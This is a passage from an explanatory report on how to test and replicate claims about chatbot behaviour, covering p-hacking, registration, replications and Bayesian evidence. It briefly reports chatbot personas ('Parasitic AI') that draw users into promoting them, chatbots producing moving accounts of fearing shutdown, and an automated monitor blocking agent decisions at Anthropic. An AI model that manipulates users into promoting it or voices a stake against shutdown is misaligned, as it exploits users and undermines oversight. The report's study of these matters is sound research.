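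The study tested 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used a neutral prompt, and some used a leading one, such as a hint that healthier choices might appear on the second day. Others added worked examples, changed the sampling settings or put ten items in one prompt. The team registered the study on AsPredicted, a public registry, on 25 March 2026. Fourteen of the models came out before the registration and six came out afterwards.

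Their main measure is the mitigation rate, the share of successful hacks that fail on the next model. Let *H*(*m*, *c*) be 1 if configuration *c* takes model *m* past the threshold and 0 if it does not, and let *m*′ be the next released model that gives valid answers with *c*. Then

mitigation rate = (number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 and *H*(*m*′, *c*) = 0) / (number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 for which *m*′ exists)

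One configuration, for example, made Claude Opus 4.5 label 6% of the reviews as AI-written. The next model, GPT 5.2 Chat, labelled none as AI-written with the same configuration, so this hack counts as blocked. Across all models, the protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (73.9%, 95% CI 54% to 88%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%, 95% CI 58% to 84%).

The first eligible model after the registration was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 came out too late for the registered list of pilot models, so using it deviated from the registration. The deviation did not inflate the result, since all five hacks were blocked when starting from GPT 5.3 Chat, the latest model on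 the list.

A dishonest researcher would choose a configuration strategically, so the team simulated registering either the one with the strongest result on the current model or the one that had worked most often so far. In both cases, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when they considered each company's models separately, though those samples were small.

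### Would the hacks have failed anyway?

Many of the hacks in the diary task were probably luck. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would choose the second day 53 or more times in about 31% of attempts. A configuration that succeeded by luck on one model would therefore fail on the next about 69% of the time, which is close to the reported 72.7%. Even a model that judged each pair correctly 80% of the time would reach 53 on these pairs by luck in about 22% of attempts.

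The paper reports the score for every model and configuration, so readers can check whether a hack on one model made a hack on the next more likely.

| Task | All valid scores past the threshold | After a hack on the previous model | After no hack on the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

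In the diary task, a configuration that had hacked the previous model was hardly more likely to pass than one that had not, and most of these hacks gave the protocol nothing to block. In the review task, however, some configurations had a tendency that persisted when the model changed. For example, putting ten reviews in one prompt took three successive models past the threshold. A hack in this task raised the chance of another from 10% to 26%. These comparisons are rough because all the scores in a task come from the same 100 items and several configurations are closely related.

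Three percentage points is a small margin, as two of the configurations show. They use the same prompt at temperature 0 and differ only in top-p, which restricts random sampling to the most likely tokens. There should be no random sampling at temperature 0, so the two should give nearly identical answers. But their diary scores differ by at least three points for six of the 18 models with valid results.

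Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would set the threshold at 59% in the diary task. They chose 53% to make small shifts visible. Only two of the 184 scores reach 59%, and neither configuration reached it again on the next model. The diary task therefore contains very little p-hacking in the usual sense, and the 72.7% is weak evidence that the protocol would stop a prompt with a strong, real bias.

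The protocol removes the advantage of searching. For 15 of the 18 models in the diary task, and 12 of the 19 with valid results in the review task, a researcher free to try all 11 configurations could have found at least one that passed. A researcher who committed to a configuration that had already worked would have succeeded on the next model about a quarter of the time. Thomas and colleagues attribute the protection to the commitment rather than to the wait for a newer model, because a researcher who only waited could search again on the new model. Registering a configuration and then running it on new diaries with the same model would probably have given much of the same protection.

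### Claims about models in general and about one model

A protocol that always returned "no effect" would block every hack, so the team also checked whether theirs could still detect real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. They then counted how often an effect they detected with one model also appeared with the next, and compared this with how often it reappeared when they retested the original model on resampled pairs. The two rates were similar, and their confidence intervals overlapped for every effect size. A large loss of power would probably have been visible, although overlapping intervals do not prove that the rates are equal.

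In this test the effect was in the diaries, so any competent model should find it. But a claim about emergent behaviour is about the model itself, so a claim that Claude Opus 4.8 has an unusual habit could still be true even if the next model from Google does not have it.

The method therefore suits claims about chat models in general. The woman with the crosswords might suspect that any good model solves more cryptic clues after reading six months of her worked examples. She could register her protocol, wait for the next eligible model and run it on that model. If the examples helped again, she could rule out a quirk of the first model as the cause, and nobody could suspect her of tuning the prompt to the new one.

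If she only wants to show that her history helps one named snapshot, she needs new clues for that snapshot, as in the original crossword protocol. Waiting for another model will not help, and it is even less useful for claims about one past conversation, such as those about the 743-day legal conversation or the lost persona Nyx.

A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 usually had a short wait for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5. These figures apply to researchers who accepted models from all four companies. For someone who accepted only Anthropic's, the mean wait would be about 28 days, based on the release dates in the paper.

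The protocol also assumes that the researcher cannot use the model before its release, but AI companies' employees and outside testers with early access can. If a company registers a test of its own next model, readers need to know who had already used that model and what they had tried.

### Who holds the registration

Thomas and colleagues' registration has a date from AsPredicted, and Grok 4.20 has a public release date, so readers can check which came first without trusting the researchers. For a model already on sale, a registry can prove only that the plan existed by a certain date and has not changed since. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher could also register several versions and cite the one that worked. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking nearly identical submissions, and OSF does so by making every registration public once any embargo ends.

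Some researchers keep the registration themselves. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one in which a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. Before each set of runs, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in one file and wrote the file's hash into its header. Zhang kept the file in a git repository, which records every change. Software recalculated the hash at each change and rejected the edit if the hash no longer matched. To correct a mistake, Zhang had to publish a new version and leave the old one in place.

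This registration prevents accidental edits and makes an honest author's changes easy to follow. Zhang also calls it irreversible, but whoever controls the repository can turn off the check, replace the file and its hash together, and rewrite the recorded history, including the dates. Readers could detect this only if someone else had kept an earlier copy or an independent record of the hash.

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) also relied on registrations held by the author. It tested software of the same name, which is intended to keep a chatbot calm when a user is hostile. Four models each produced replies with and without the software, and the same four models judged how heated every reply was, which gave 16 comparisons. The registered criterion required the software to win all 16. It won 15 and narrowly lost the other, and the results section states plainly that it missed the criterion. The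 abstract reports the 15 wins and the loss but does not mention the criterion.

Sharma had locked the first plan, which covered three models, on 10 June 2026 and seen the results a day later. The software had already lost the same comparison in those results. Sharma registered the addition of a fourth model on 20 June, after the failure was known, but kept the earlier results unchanged, so the new model could not turn the original failure into a pass. An author willing to alter the plan could have loosened the criterion at this point. Sharma did not, which is a reason to believe the dates, though readers still cannot confirm them independently.

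Sharma published the models' replies with their hashes but withheld the test messages, because published messages could end up in future training data. Outsiders can therefore rescore the replies but cannot replicate the study.

| Where the plan is | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry, for a model already on sale | The plan existed by a certain date and has not changed | Nobody had already run the test, and there are no rival plans elsewhere |
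| Public registry, for a model not yet released | The plan is also older than public access to the model | The researcher had no early access |
| The author's own repository, with hashes | The file matches the hash | The date, and that the author did not replace the file and the hash together |
| The author's own repository, with the hash also in a public registry | The file existed by the registry's date and has not changed | The same as for a public registry |

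An author who prefers a repository can get the benefit of the last row in a few minutes by posting the hash to a public registry before the first run.

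## What a successful or failed replication shows

Suppose a stranger runs the woman's crossword protocol with 150 new clues and finds that the model does no better with her full history than in a fresh chat. The stranger may conclude that the claim was never true, while the woman may reply that the company has changed the model. Either could be right, and three other explanations fit the result equally well.

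| Explanation | How it might happen | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The replication was faulty | The stranger's software cut the history file short | Read the raw replies and add a test with a known result, such as asking the model to quote a clue from the first month |
| The protocol was incomplete | The woman used a larger reasoning budget and forgot to report it | Ask her for the missing detail or try each plausible setting: the effect returns with one of them |
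| The model changed | The stranger used a newer snapshot | Run the old and new snapshots in the same week: the effect appears only on the old one |
| The effect is narrow | The history helps only with one setter's style | Use new clues from both setters in one test: the effect appears only with the original setter's |
| The original was a false positive | The woman's clues happened to suit the full history | Run a larger test with the original snapshot, the complete protocol and new clues from the original setter: the effect does not appear |

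Checking the replication for faults should come first because it takes the least effort and a faulty replication provides no evidence about the other four explanations. A false positive should be considered last because no single observation identifies it. It remains as the explanation when a sound, large test under the original conditions finds no effect.

If the provider has withdrawn the original snapshot, nobody can run the third or fifth check, and the failure may stay unexplained. In that case, neither the woman nor the stranger can tell whether the old model had the ability.

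Testers can easily mistake faults in their own software for faults in a model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited their own evaluation, which gave models the same prompt several times and checked whether they listed the same rules and conditions from it each time. One model, deepseek-v3.1:671b, returned no successful result in 27 logged attempts, and Sarkar at first thought it was inaccessible.

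The audit found that a more likely cause was the client timeout, which is how long the tester's software waits for a reply before giving up. A slow model would score zero under a short timeout, however good its answers were. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not confirm the cause, because the service no longer offered the model. Four of the eight models in the final ranking also became unavailable within ten weeks. Sending one trial request with no time limit before the main run would probably have exposed the problem while it could still be fixed.

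### Comparing two results by size

Before looking for an explanation, the stranger should check that the two results really disagree. Suppose the woman's long chat solved 12 of 20 clues (60%) and the stranger's copy of it solved 45 of 100 (45%). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of clues, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

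The difference between the two results is 15 ± 24 percentage points, or roughly −9 to +39. That interval includes both zero and a fall of 30 points, so the second result neither refutes nor confirms the first. Most of the uncertainty comes from the woman's small sample of 20 clues. Even if the stranger tested a million, the interval would still extend about 21 points either way. If both had tested ten times as many clues and got 120 of 200 and 450 of 1,000, the interval would run from about 7.5 to 22.5 points, and the results would clearly differ.

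Checking only whether both results were significant can suggest a disagreement where none exists. Suppose the original test found that the full history added 20 points, with an interval from 5 to 35, and the replication found a gain of 10 points, with an interval from −3 to 23. Only the first result is significant, but the interval for the 10-point difference between them runs from about −10 to +30, which includes zero. Averaging the two gains, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a gain of about 14 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 24. Together, the results still support a gain, though probably a smaller one than the original test found.

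That average will be too high if the woman published her result because it was striking. The psychology replications described earlier found effects about half the original size on average, so a replicator should expect a smaller effect and plan a larger test than the original.

Rankings need the same caution. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts and re-ranked the eight models, the worst model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the top model stayed first in only 68%. A second study that put another model first would hardly contradict Sarkar's.

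### Successes that repeat a flaw

A successful replication makes chance a much less likely explanation for the original result, but any error in the protocol will usually affect both studies. If the woman's protocol added "You've become so good at these!" to every full-history test, a hundred strangers could confirm that the full history did better, and the encouragement might still be the reason. The faulty grading loop in the MIT exam preprint would likewise have produced an excellent score every time someone ran it. To find such a flaw, a replicator has to change the suspect part of the protocol and keep everything else the same.

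*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) is a successful replication with a limitation of this kind. It repeats part of FeedbackEval, a study of how well models repair faulty Python programs when they receive different kinds of feedback. The original researchers had released their data, faulty programs, feedback and scoring scripts, which made a close repeat possible. Lalonde and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt at each of 394 tasks with each kind of feedback. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired.

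| Feedback | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, replication | Claude, original | Claude, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human comment | 50.1 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Report from a code checker | 55.6 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 58.2 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Results of failed tests | 61.7 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

No score moved by more than three points, and test results were the most useful feedback in all four columns. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the "human" comments, and the replication reused them, so the close agreement in the first row does not show that programmers' comments help less than a bare request to fix the code.

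The overall scores also obscure changes on the individual sets of tasks. With test feedback, GPT-4o's score fell from 85.6% to 78.7% on one of the two sets and rose from 37.8% to 42.1% on the other. The first set has 164 tasks, so the new score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and chance could account for much of the fall.

Lalonde and colleagues left out one of the original experiments because its list of 100 randomly chosen tasks and the tests for them were not public. If they had chosen 100 new tasks and rewritten the tests, they could not have told whether those changes caused any difference in the result.

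Lalonde and colleagues also tried the idea on 100 faulty Java programs, where supplying test results did not work significantly better than the bare request. The original finding may therefore be narrow. But the Java experiment differed in more than the programming language. It used GPT-4o-mini to make the repairs, a language model to create all the faults, and a different testing tool. Any of these differences could explain the result, so they call the experiment exploratory.

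### Prompting techniques that no longer helped

Some early claims about chat models were that certain prompt wordings improved their reasoning. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested five prompting techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work step by step. Others appealed to emotion, told the model to answer as an expert, or had it read the question twice. The researchers used questions from five reasoning benchmarks, which they checked by hand, and found that almost none of the techniques made a statistically significant difference.

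Vaugrante and colleagues attribute this partly to weak methods in the earlier research. Changes in the models may also explain it, at least for chain-of-thought prompting, because a model that already works step by step gains little from being told to. Researchers would need the original models to tell the two explanations apart, but companies have withdrawn many of them. All six models in the 2024 study are also old now, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

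The later FeedbackEval replication also found little benefit from elaborate prompts. It compared seven versions of the repair prompt, some with additions and some with parts removed. The average score was 50.8%, close to the original 50.1%, but the prompts' ranking changed. In the original, the standard prompt tied for first with chain-of-thought at 52.6%. In the replication, it came fifth at 49.5%, while chain-of-thought led with 53.7%.

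Lalonde and colleagues conclude that, as in the original study, prompting techniques moderately improve on the standard prompt. However, no variant in the original study beat the standard prompt. The differences between prompts were small in both studies, but the best prompt was not the same. In the Java experiment, chain-of-thought prompting raised the cost without a statistically supported gain.

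### Five runnable studies out of 69

Most attempts to repeat a study of a commercial model may end before any results can be compared. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's services, and 18 of those seemed at first to come with complete, working code and data, but only five proved fit for what the researchers call reproduction. This report counts their attempts as replications because they collected new outputs.

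They ran each study up to 30 times, or until it had cost about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range covering 95% of their own results.

| Task | Published figures | New results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 79.9% success from Python, 85.5% from Go | 46–55% from Python, 50–55% from Go | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code, with extra information in the prompt | Scores of 17.0 for Java, 16.4 for Python, 20.0 for PHP | 19.0–19.6, 14.5–15.5 and 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
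| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 26 figures | 5 within the new range | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | Figures for 8 versions of the prompt | About two-thirds within the new range | Partly reproduced |
| Sorting entries in computer logs | 32 figures | 25 within the new range, the rest close | Partly reproduced |

The last column counts the Java summaries as a failure, although they scored higher than before, because the comparison between prompts matters more to readers of that paper than the score. The extra information still helped slightly with Java, but with Python and PHP the model now did worse with it than without.

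The security study passed partly because its results varied so much. With one prompt, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% between runs. Almost any published figure in that range would have counted as reproduced. The log study is better evidence of a stable result, since its figures barely changed.

The drop of about 30 points in program translation is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The original paper named only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot. They also had to build the environment that ran the translated programs. If the original translations still exist, someone could run them in the new environment. If about 80% passed, the environment would be sound and the drop would come from the model or its settings. If only half passed, the environment would be the most likely cause.

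Similar doubts affect the other two failures. The summary paper did not specify which version of GPT-3.5 was used. The search-pattern paper specified the June 2023 version, but Angermeir and colleagues used a later one and had to rebuild the missing scoring code. None of the three failures is good evidence that the original researchers reported a false positive.

Of the 64 papers that did not qualify, 51 fell at the first inspection because they lacked usable code or data. The other 13 had one or more of these problems:

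| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Unspecified versions of supporting software | 4 |
| Errors in the code | 4 |
| A model that was no longer available | 3 |
| Incomplete instructions | 3 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 1 |
| An outside service that had changed | 1 |

The unavailable models are the only problem specific to commercial AI, and careful researchers could have prevented most of the others. A badge from the Association for Computing Machinery certifies that a paper's materials are reusable, but about half of the papers with that badge did not meet its requirements a year later.

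The figure of five out of 69 measures how often a stranger could run a study from the published materials alone, because Angermeir and colleagues deliberately did not ask the original researchers for help. It does not mean that the other 64 findings were wrong. The original researchers might have supplied some of the missing files if asked. The sample also covers only two conferences, and at one of them the team considered only papers with a badge.

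### Did GPT-4o show cognitive dissonance?

The main disagreement in the studies so far was about scores. People can also disagree about what the scores mean after a replication confirms them, as happened with a 2025 paper on GPT-4o in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. In a standard experiment, volunteers write an essay against their own view, which then tends to move towards the essay's position, and moves more if they believe they chose freely to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four seven-point scales. In a control condition, it wrote about the normal distribution. The researchers used ChatGPT's website with memory off and told the model to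 ignore the essay when rating him.

The preprint describes two pre-registered studies. The team collected the first study's 150 conversations on 14–20 October 2024 and registered the research on 21 October. The researchers say they did not examine the data until after registering. The second study had 900 conversations, all collected after registration, and added the comparison of choice with no choice. In both studies, the model sometimes described Putin in words that did not match the number it gave. The plan had no rule for this mismatch between words and number, so the team decided afterwards to combine the two and also report each separately.

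The second study produced these average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of Putin essay was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three-quarters of the effect appeared even when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accepted that earlier text in the context could explain that part. They based their larger claim on the increase with choice, which they took as a sign that GPT-4o had developed a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they said this did not imply consciousness. To check whether the model had written better essays when offered a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays. Allowing for those ratings did not noticeably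 reduce the effect.

The increase was large for the favourable essays but only about a quarter of a standard deviation for the hostile ones. A replication of the same size would miss a real effect that small about four times in ten, so a critic who reran only the hostile-essay comparison and found nothing would have learned little.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied in a letter to PNAS, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times, once through the chat website, once through the API, and once with the whole exchange combined into a single text. The only change was that GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations and the user supplied it in others. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay every time, whoever had written it.

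This replication succeeded, and its success counts against the original interpretation of the first study. People feel dissonance about their own actions, so dissonance isn't needed to explain a shift that also follows someone else's essay. If the shift were clearly larger after the model's own essays, though, authorship would still play some role.

However, the letter does not report a new test of the effect of choice, the comparison on which Lehr and colleagues had based their claim about selfhood. Cummins and colleagues instead argue against that claim by pointing out that everything a language model writes depends on its context, and that small changes to a prompt often have odd effects that nobody attributes to a self.

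In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human. They had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that their results did not indicate sentience. They also presented new data that, in their view, invalidate the critics' evidence. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the researchers, was less careful in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025). She said the shift was much larger when GPT "believed" it had chosen freely, although the experiment measured ratings rather than beliefs.

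The wording of the printed prompts could also explain the increase. In the choice condition, the researchers told the model it could choose freely, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the no-choice condition, they told it that it "must" write a particular essay and added "I insist". Besides choice, the prompts therefore differed in tone and in the reason given for the request. Either of these differences could have affected the later ratings, and an exact replication would copy both.

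A better test would give every conversation the same polite explanation that the researchers needed more favourable essays. Half the prompts would say "Please write one" and the other half "Please write one, or a critical one if you prefer". If the increase disappeared, the original wording would be the likely cause. If it remained, the tester could offer the choice and then insert an essay from another conversation as though the model had just written it. An equally large increase would show that the words in the context were enough to produce the effect, whether or not the model had made a choice.

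GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, so the tester would have to use a snapshot in the API. The tester should run the original prompts first, because if they no longer produced the increase on the snapshot, the new prompts could not explain its absence.

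## How much evidence a claim needs

Most claims about chatbots are never replicated, so people have to decide what to do about them without that evidence. How much evidence they need depends on the decision. A report can be worth investigating even if it is almost certainly wrong, and a company may have good reason to change its product before anyone knows whether the report is right.

Suppose a user reports that, after several hundred turns, a company's chatbot stops telling people with chest pain to see a doctor. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that long conversations really have this effect. Checking would take $2,000 of staff time. If the report is true, the behaviour will do $500,000 worth of harm before anyone else notices. Capping the length of conversations would prevent the harm but cost $50,000 in lost business. A step is worth taking if

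*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the report is true, *L* is the loss the step would prevent and *C* is its cost. With these invented figures, the check is worthwhile above about 0.4% and the cap above 10%. Believing the report, in the sense of stating it as fact, might require 95%. At 1%, the company should therefore investigate but leave the product alone. At 14% it should introduce the cap, although the report is still probably false.

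Acting does not always require less certainty than believing. If the only remedy cost $490,000, the company would need to be 98% sure.

AI companies have written similar thresholds into their safety policies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

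Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour such thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count. A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He would let companies loosen a rule on good evidence, but would demand much more of it when a release is pending. Testers fix a pass mark before seeing the results to avoid making similar exceptions.

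### Bayes' rule from a prior of 1%

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The company's starting probability, or prior, of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose the user shows the conversation to another chatbot, which endorses the claim. If that chatbot endorses 95% of such claims when they are true and 50% when they are false, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 1.9 to 99, or a probability of about 1.9%. The endorsement adds little because the chatbot endorses half of the false claims.

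If a registered test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. One success raises the probability that the claim is true from 1% to about 14%, a second independent success raises it to about 72%, and a third raises it to about 98%. If the second test fails instead, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls from 14% to about 3%.

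The inputs are assumptions. The 1% is a judgement, and the chatbot's two rates are invented, though anyone could estimate the 50% by showing the chatbot ordinary conversations, each with an excited description, and counting how many it endorses. The 80% applies only if the effect is at least as large as the one the tester planned for, and the 5% only if the tester followed the plan. Someone who tries 15 independent prompts and reports the best has a false-positive rate of 54%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9, which makes the result no stronger as evidence than the chatbot's endorsement.

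Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Nine independent endorsements would raise the probability from 1% to about 77%. That figure does not apply to the nine validators of the 743-day legal conversation, because they all relied on the claimant's account.

Registered tests have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the protocol has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every test succeed, even if the claim is false. Two successes then raise the claim's probability from 1% to only about 11%, instead of 72%.

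### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports it if "extraordinary" means a very low prior for the claim and a very high likelihood ratio for the evidence. The table applies the same assumed ratios to four priors.

| Prior | One chatbot endorsement | One registered success | Two | Three |
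|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 10% | 17% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 66% | 94% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

A claim with a prior probability of 50% needs a total likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95%, and one with a prior of 1% needs about 1,900. No single piece of evidence has to be remarkable, because three ordinary tests with a likelihood ratio of 16 each have a combined ratio of 4,096 if they are independent.

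A dull count of right and wrong answers in two conditions can be much stronger evidence than a chatbot's moving account of its fear of being turned off. People often take "extraordinary evidence" to mean something astonishing, like such an account, but chat models readily write these when a conversation invites them, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

Critics can also use the slogan to dismiss almost any report easily, by choosing a small enough prior. They should therefore say roughly what prior they are using and why, for example by estimating how many earlier reports of the same kind survived a careful test. Two readers who disagree about the prior can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and each can apply it to their own prior.

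They also need to agree which of the five strengths of claim they are judging, because the weakest claim, that a model produced a certain output, is rarely extraordinary.

### LessWrong's rule against case studies

LessWrong rejected the first of the two posts about the legal conversation under its "No Basic LLM Case Studies" rule. The rejection notice on that post, by Riddick, gives three reasons: such case studies are almost always very similar, their authors are usually wrong about how novel or interesting the case is, and most of the cases seem to be instances of "Parasitic AI", the site's term for chatbot personas that draw users into promoting them.

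The LessWrong post *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* lists the common features of these cases. The chatbot chooses a name for itself, often Nova, and expresses gratitude or spiritual bliss. It and the user discover a new framework for making AI safe, often involving evolution or recursion. The chatbot may also recommend posting the discovery on LessWrong.

The rule makes sense when false reports take almost no effort to produce. A chatbot can write a long, technical-looking paper in minutes, and a careful reader might need an hour to find out what is wrong with it. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 such reports, ten of them true. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or 100 hours for each true report. Rejecting a report takes seconds. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a moderator describes ticking reasons on a list, and each ticked reason sends the user a longer explanation.

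However, the forum also rejects the ten true reports. The moderators allow for exceptions by writing "almost always" and "usually", but a writer whose report is an exception can't learn from a standard notice what test would have answered the objection. LessWrong keeps rejected posts in a public section, so researchers can still find them.

A thousand similar reports that a chatbot woke up and chose the name Nova provide little evidence that any chatbot woke up, but they do provide evidence that chatbots often lead people to think so. Researchers could measure this behaviour and companies might want to prevent it, so a forum that rejects each report can still count them.

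A short form could reduce the time moderators spend applying the rule. Submitters would give the exact prompt, the model's name, the date, the number of attempts and the result of pasting the same history into a fresh chat. If the form stopped 90% of the false reports and 20% of the true ones, about 107 would remain, eight of them true, and moderators would spend about 13 hours on each true report instead of 100. Those rates are guesses. A chatbot could fill in the form as easily as it wrote the paper, so the form would work only if moderators tried some of the prompts themselves.

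The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site with many of the same readers, uses labels for a related problem. It previously asked writers to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed it unnecessarily, and others claimed to have edited chatbot text substantially when they had not. In July 2026 it began to label posts automatically with a score from Pangram, software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Readers can still see the post and decide how much attention to give it, but the score does not measure whether the post's claims are true.

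### Who has to produce the evidence

Critics argue that strict standards favour people with money and access. The crossword protocol needs 600 conversations, a programmer and an independent clue-setter. Testing a claim about a model's inner state may require the model's activations, which outsiders cannot get for Claude or ChatGPT. Riddick, a retired state auditor, had long experience of documentary evidence, but he had no laboratory and conducted his lawsuit without an attorney. If forums and journals consider claims only from people who can afford a registered test, most of those claims will come from universities and from the companies whose products are in question.

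This is a strong argument for investigating claims on little evidence, but a much weaker one for believing them, because a claim does not become more probable when its author can't afford to test it. The best response to a promising report from an outsider is for someone better funded to run the test.

Others would put the burden of proof on companies, which may hold the logs, the old weights and the system prompts. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in *When AI builds itself*, which states that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that finding out requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

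However, companies cannot rerun every conversation in which a user thinks something remarkable happened, and they may need consent to read them. They also have a stake in the result. A refusal to release records is weak evidence against them, because they withhold most records anyway. If a company would refuse 95% of the time when a complaint was true and 90% of the time when it was false, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

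It is fair for each side to produce the records it holds. The user would supply the conversation, the date and the failures, and the company would identify the model snapshot and the instructions. Whoever makes a claim still has to support it, including a company making claims about its own models.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the figure in a set of public measurements, with others on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

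According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built a prototype index from internal work records, including Slack messages. It rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Level | Meaning | Result for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | Not given separately |
| AL3, "collaborates" | The AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
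| AL4, "leads" | The AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The AI works with no person involved | None |

"Leads" is therefore a weaker word here than it sounds, since a person still sets the task and supervises it.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Small rating errors could inflate the figure. If the true share of AL4 work were 20%, a judge that identified all of it but also wrongly rated 8% of the other work as AL4 would report about 26%. The rise since February is harder to explain this way, because a judge that readily rated other work as AL4 would have reported more than 1% then. This reasoning holds only if the same version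 of the judge rated both months by the same rules.

Outsiders can check the definitions and some of the arithmetic. For example, Anthropic reported that an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000, of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August. Those figures agree, and they imply at least 21,000 blocked decisions. Outsiders cannot check whether the monitor blocked the right ones, and they cannot recalculate the 26% without the internal records.

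According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, other laboratories could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. That would test whether the method works elsewhere, but not whether Anthropic's figure is right. To check the figure, outsiders could draw 200 pieces of work at random from Anthropic's records and have two people score them without seeing the model's ratings. If they also found 26%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six points. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and these evaluators would monitor measurements like this one.

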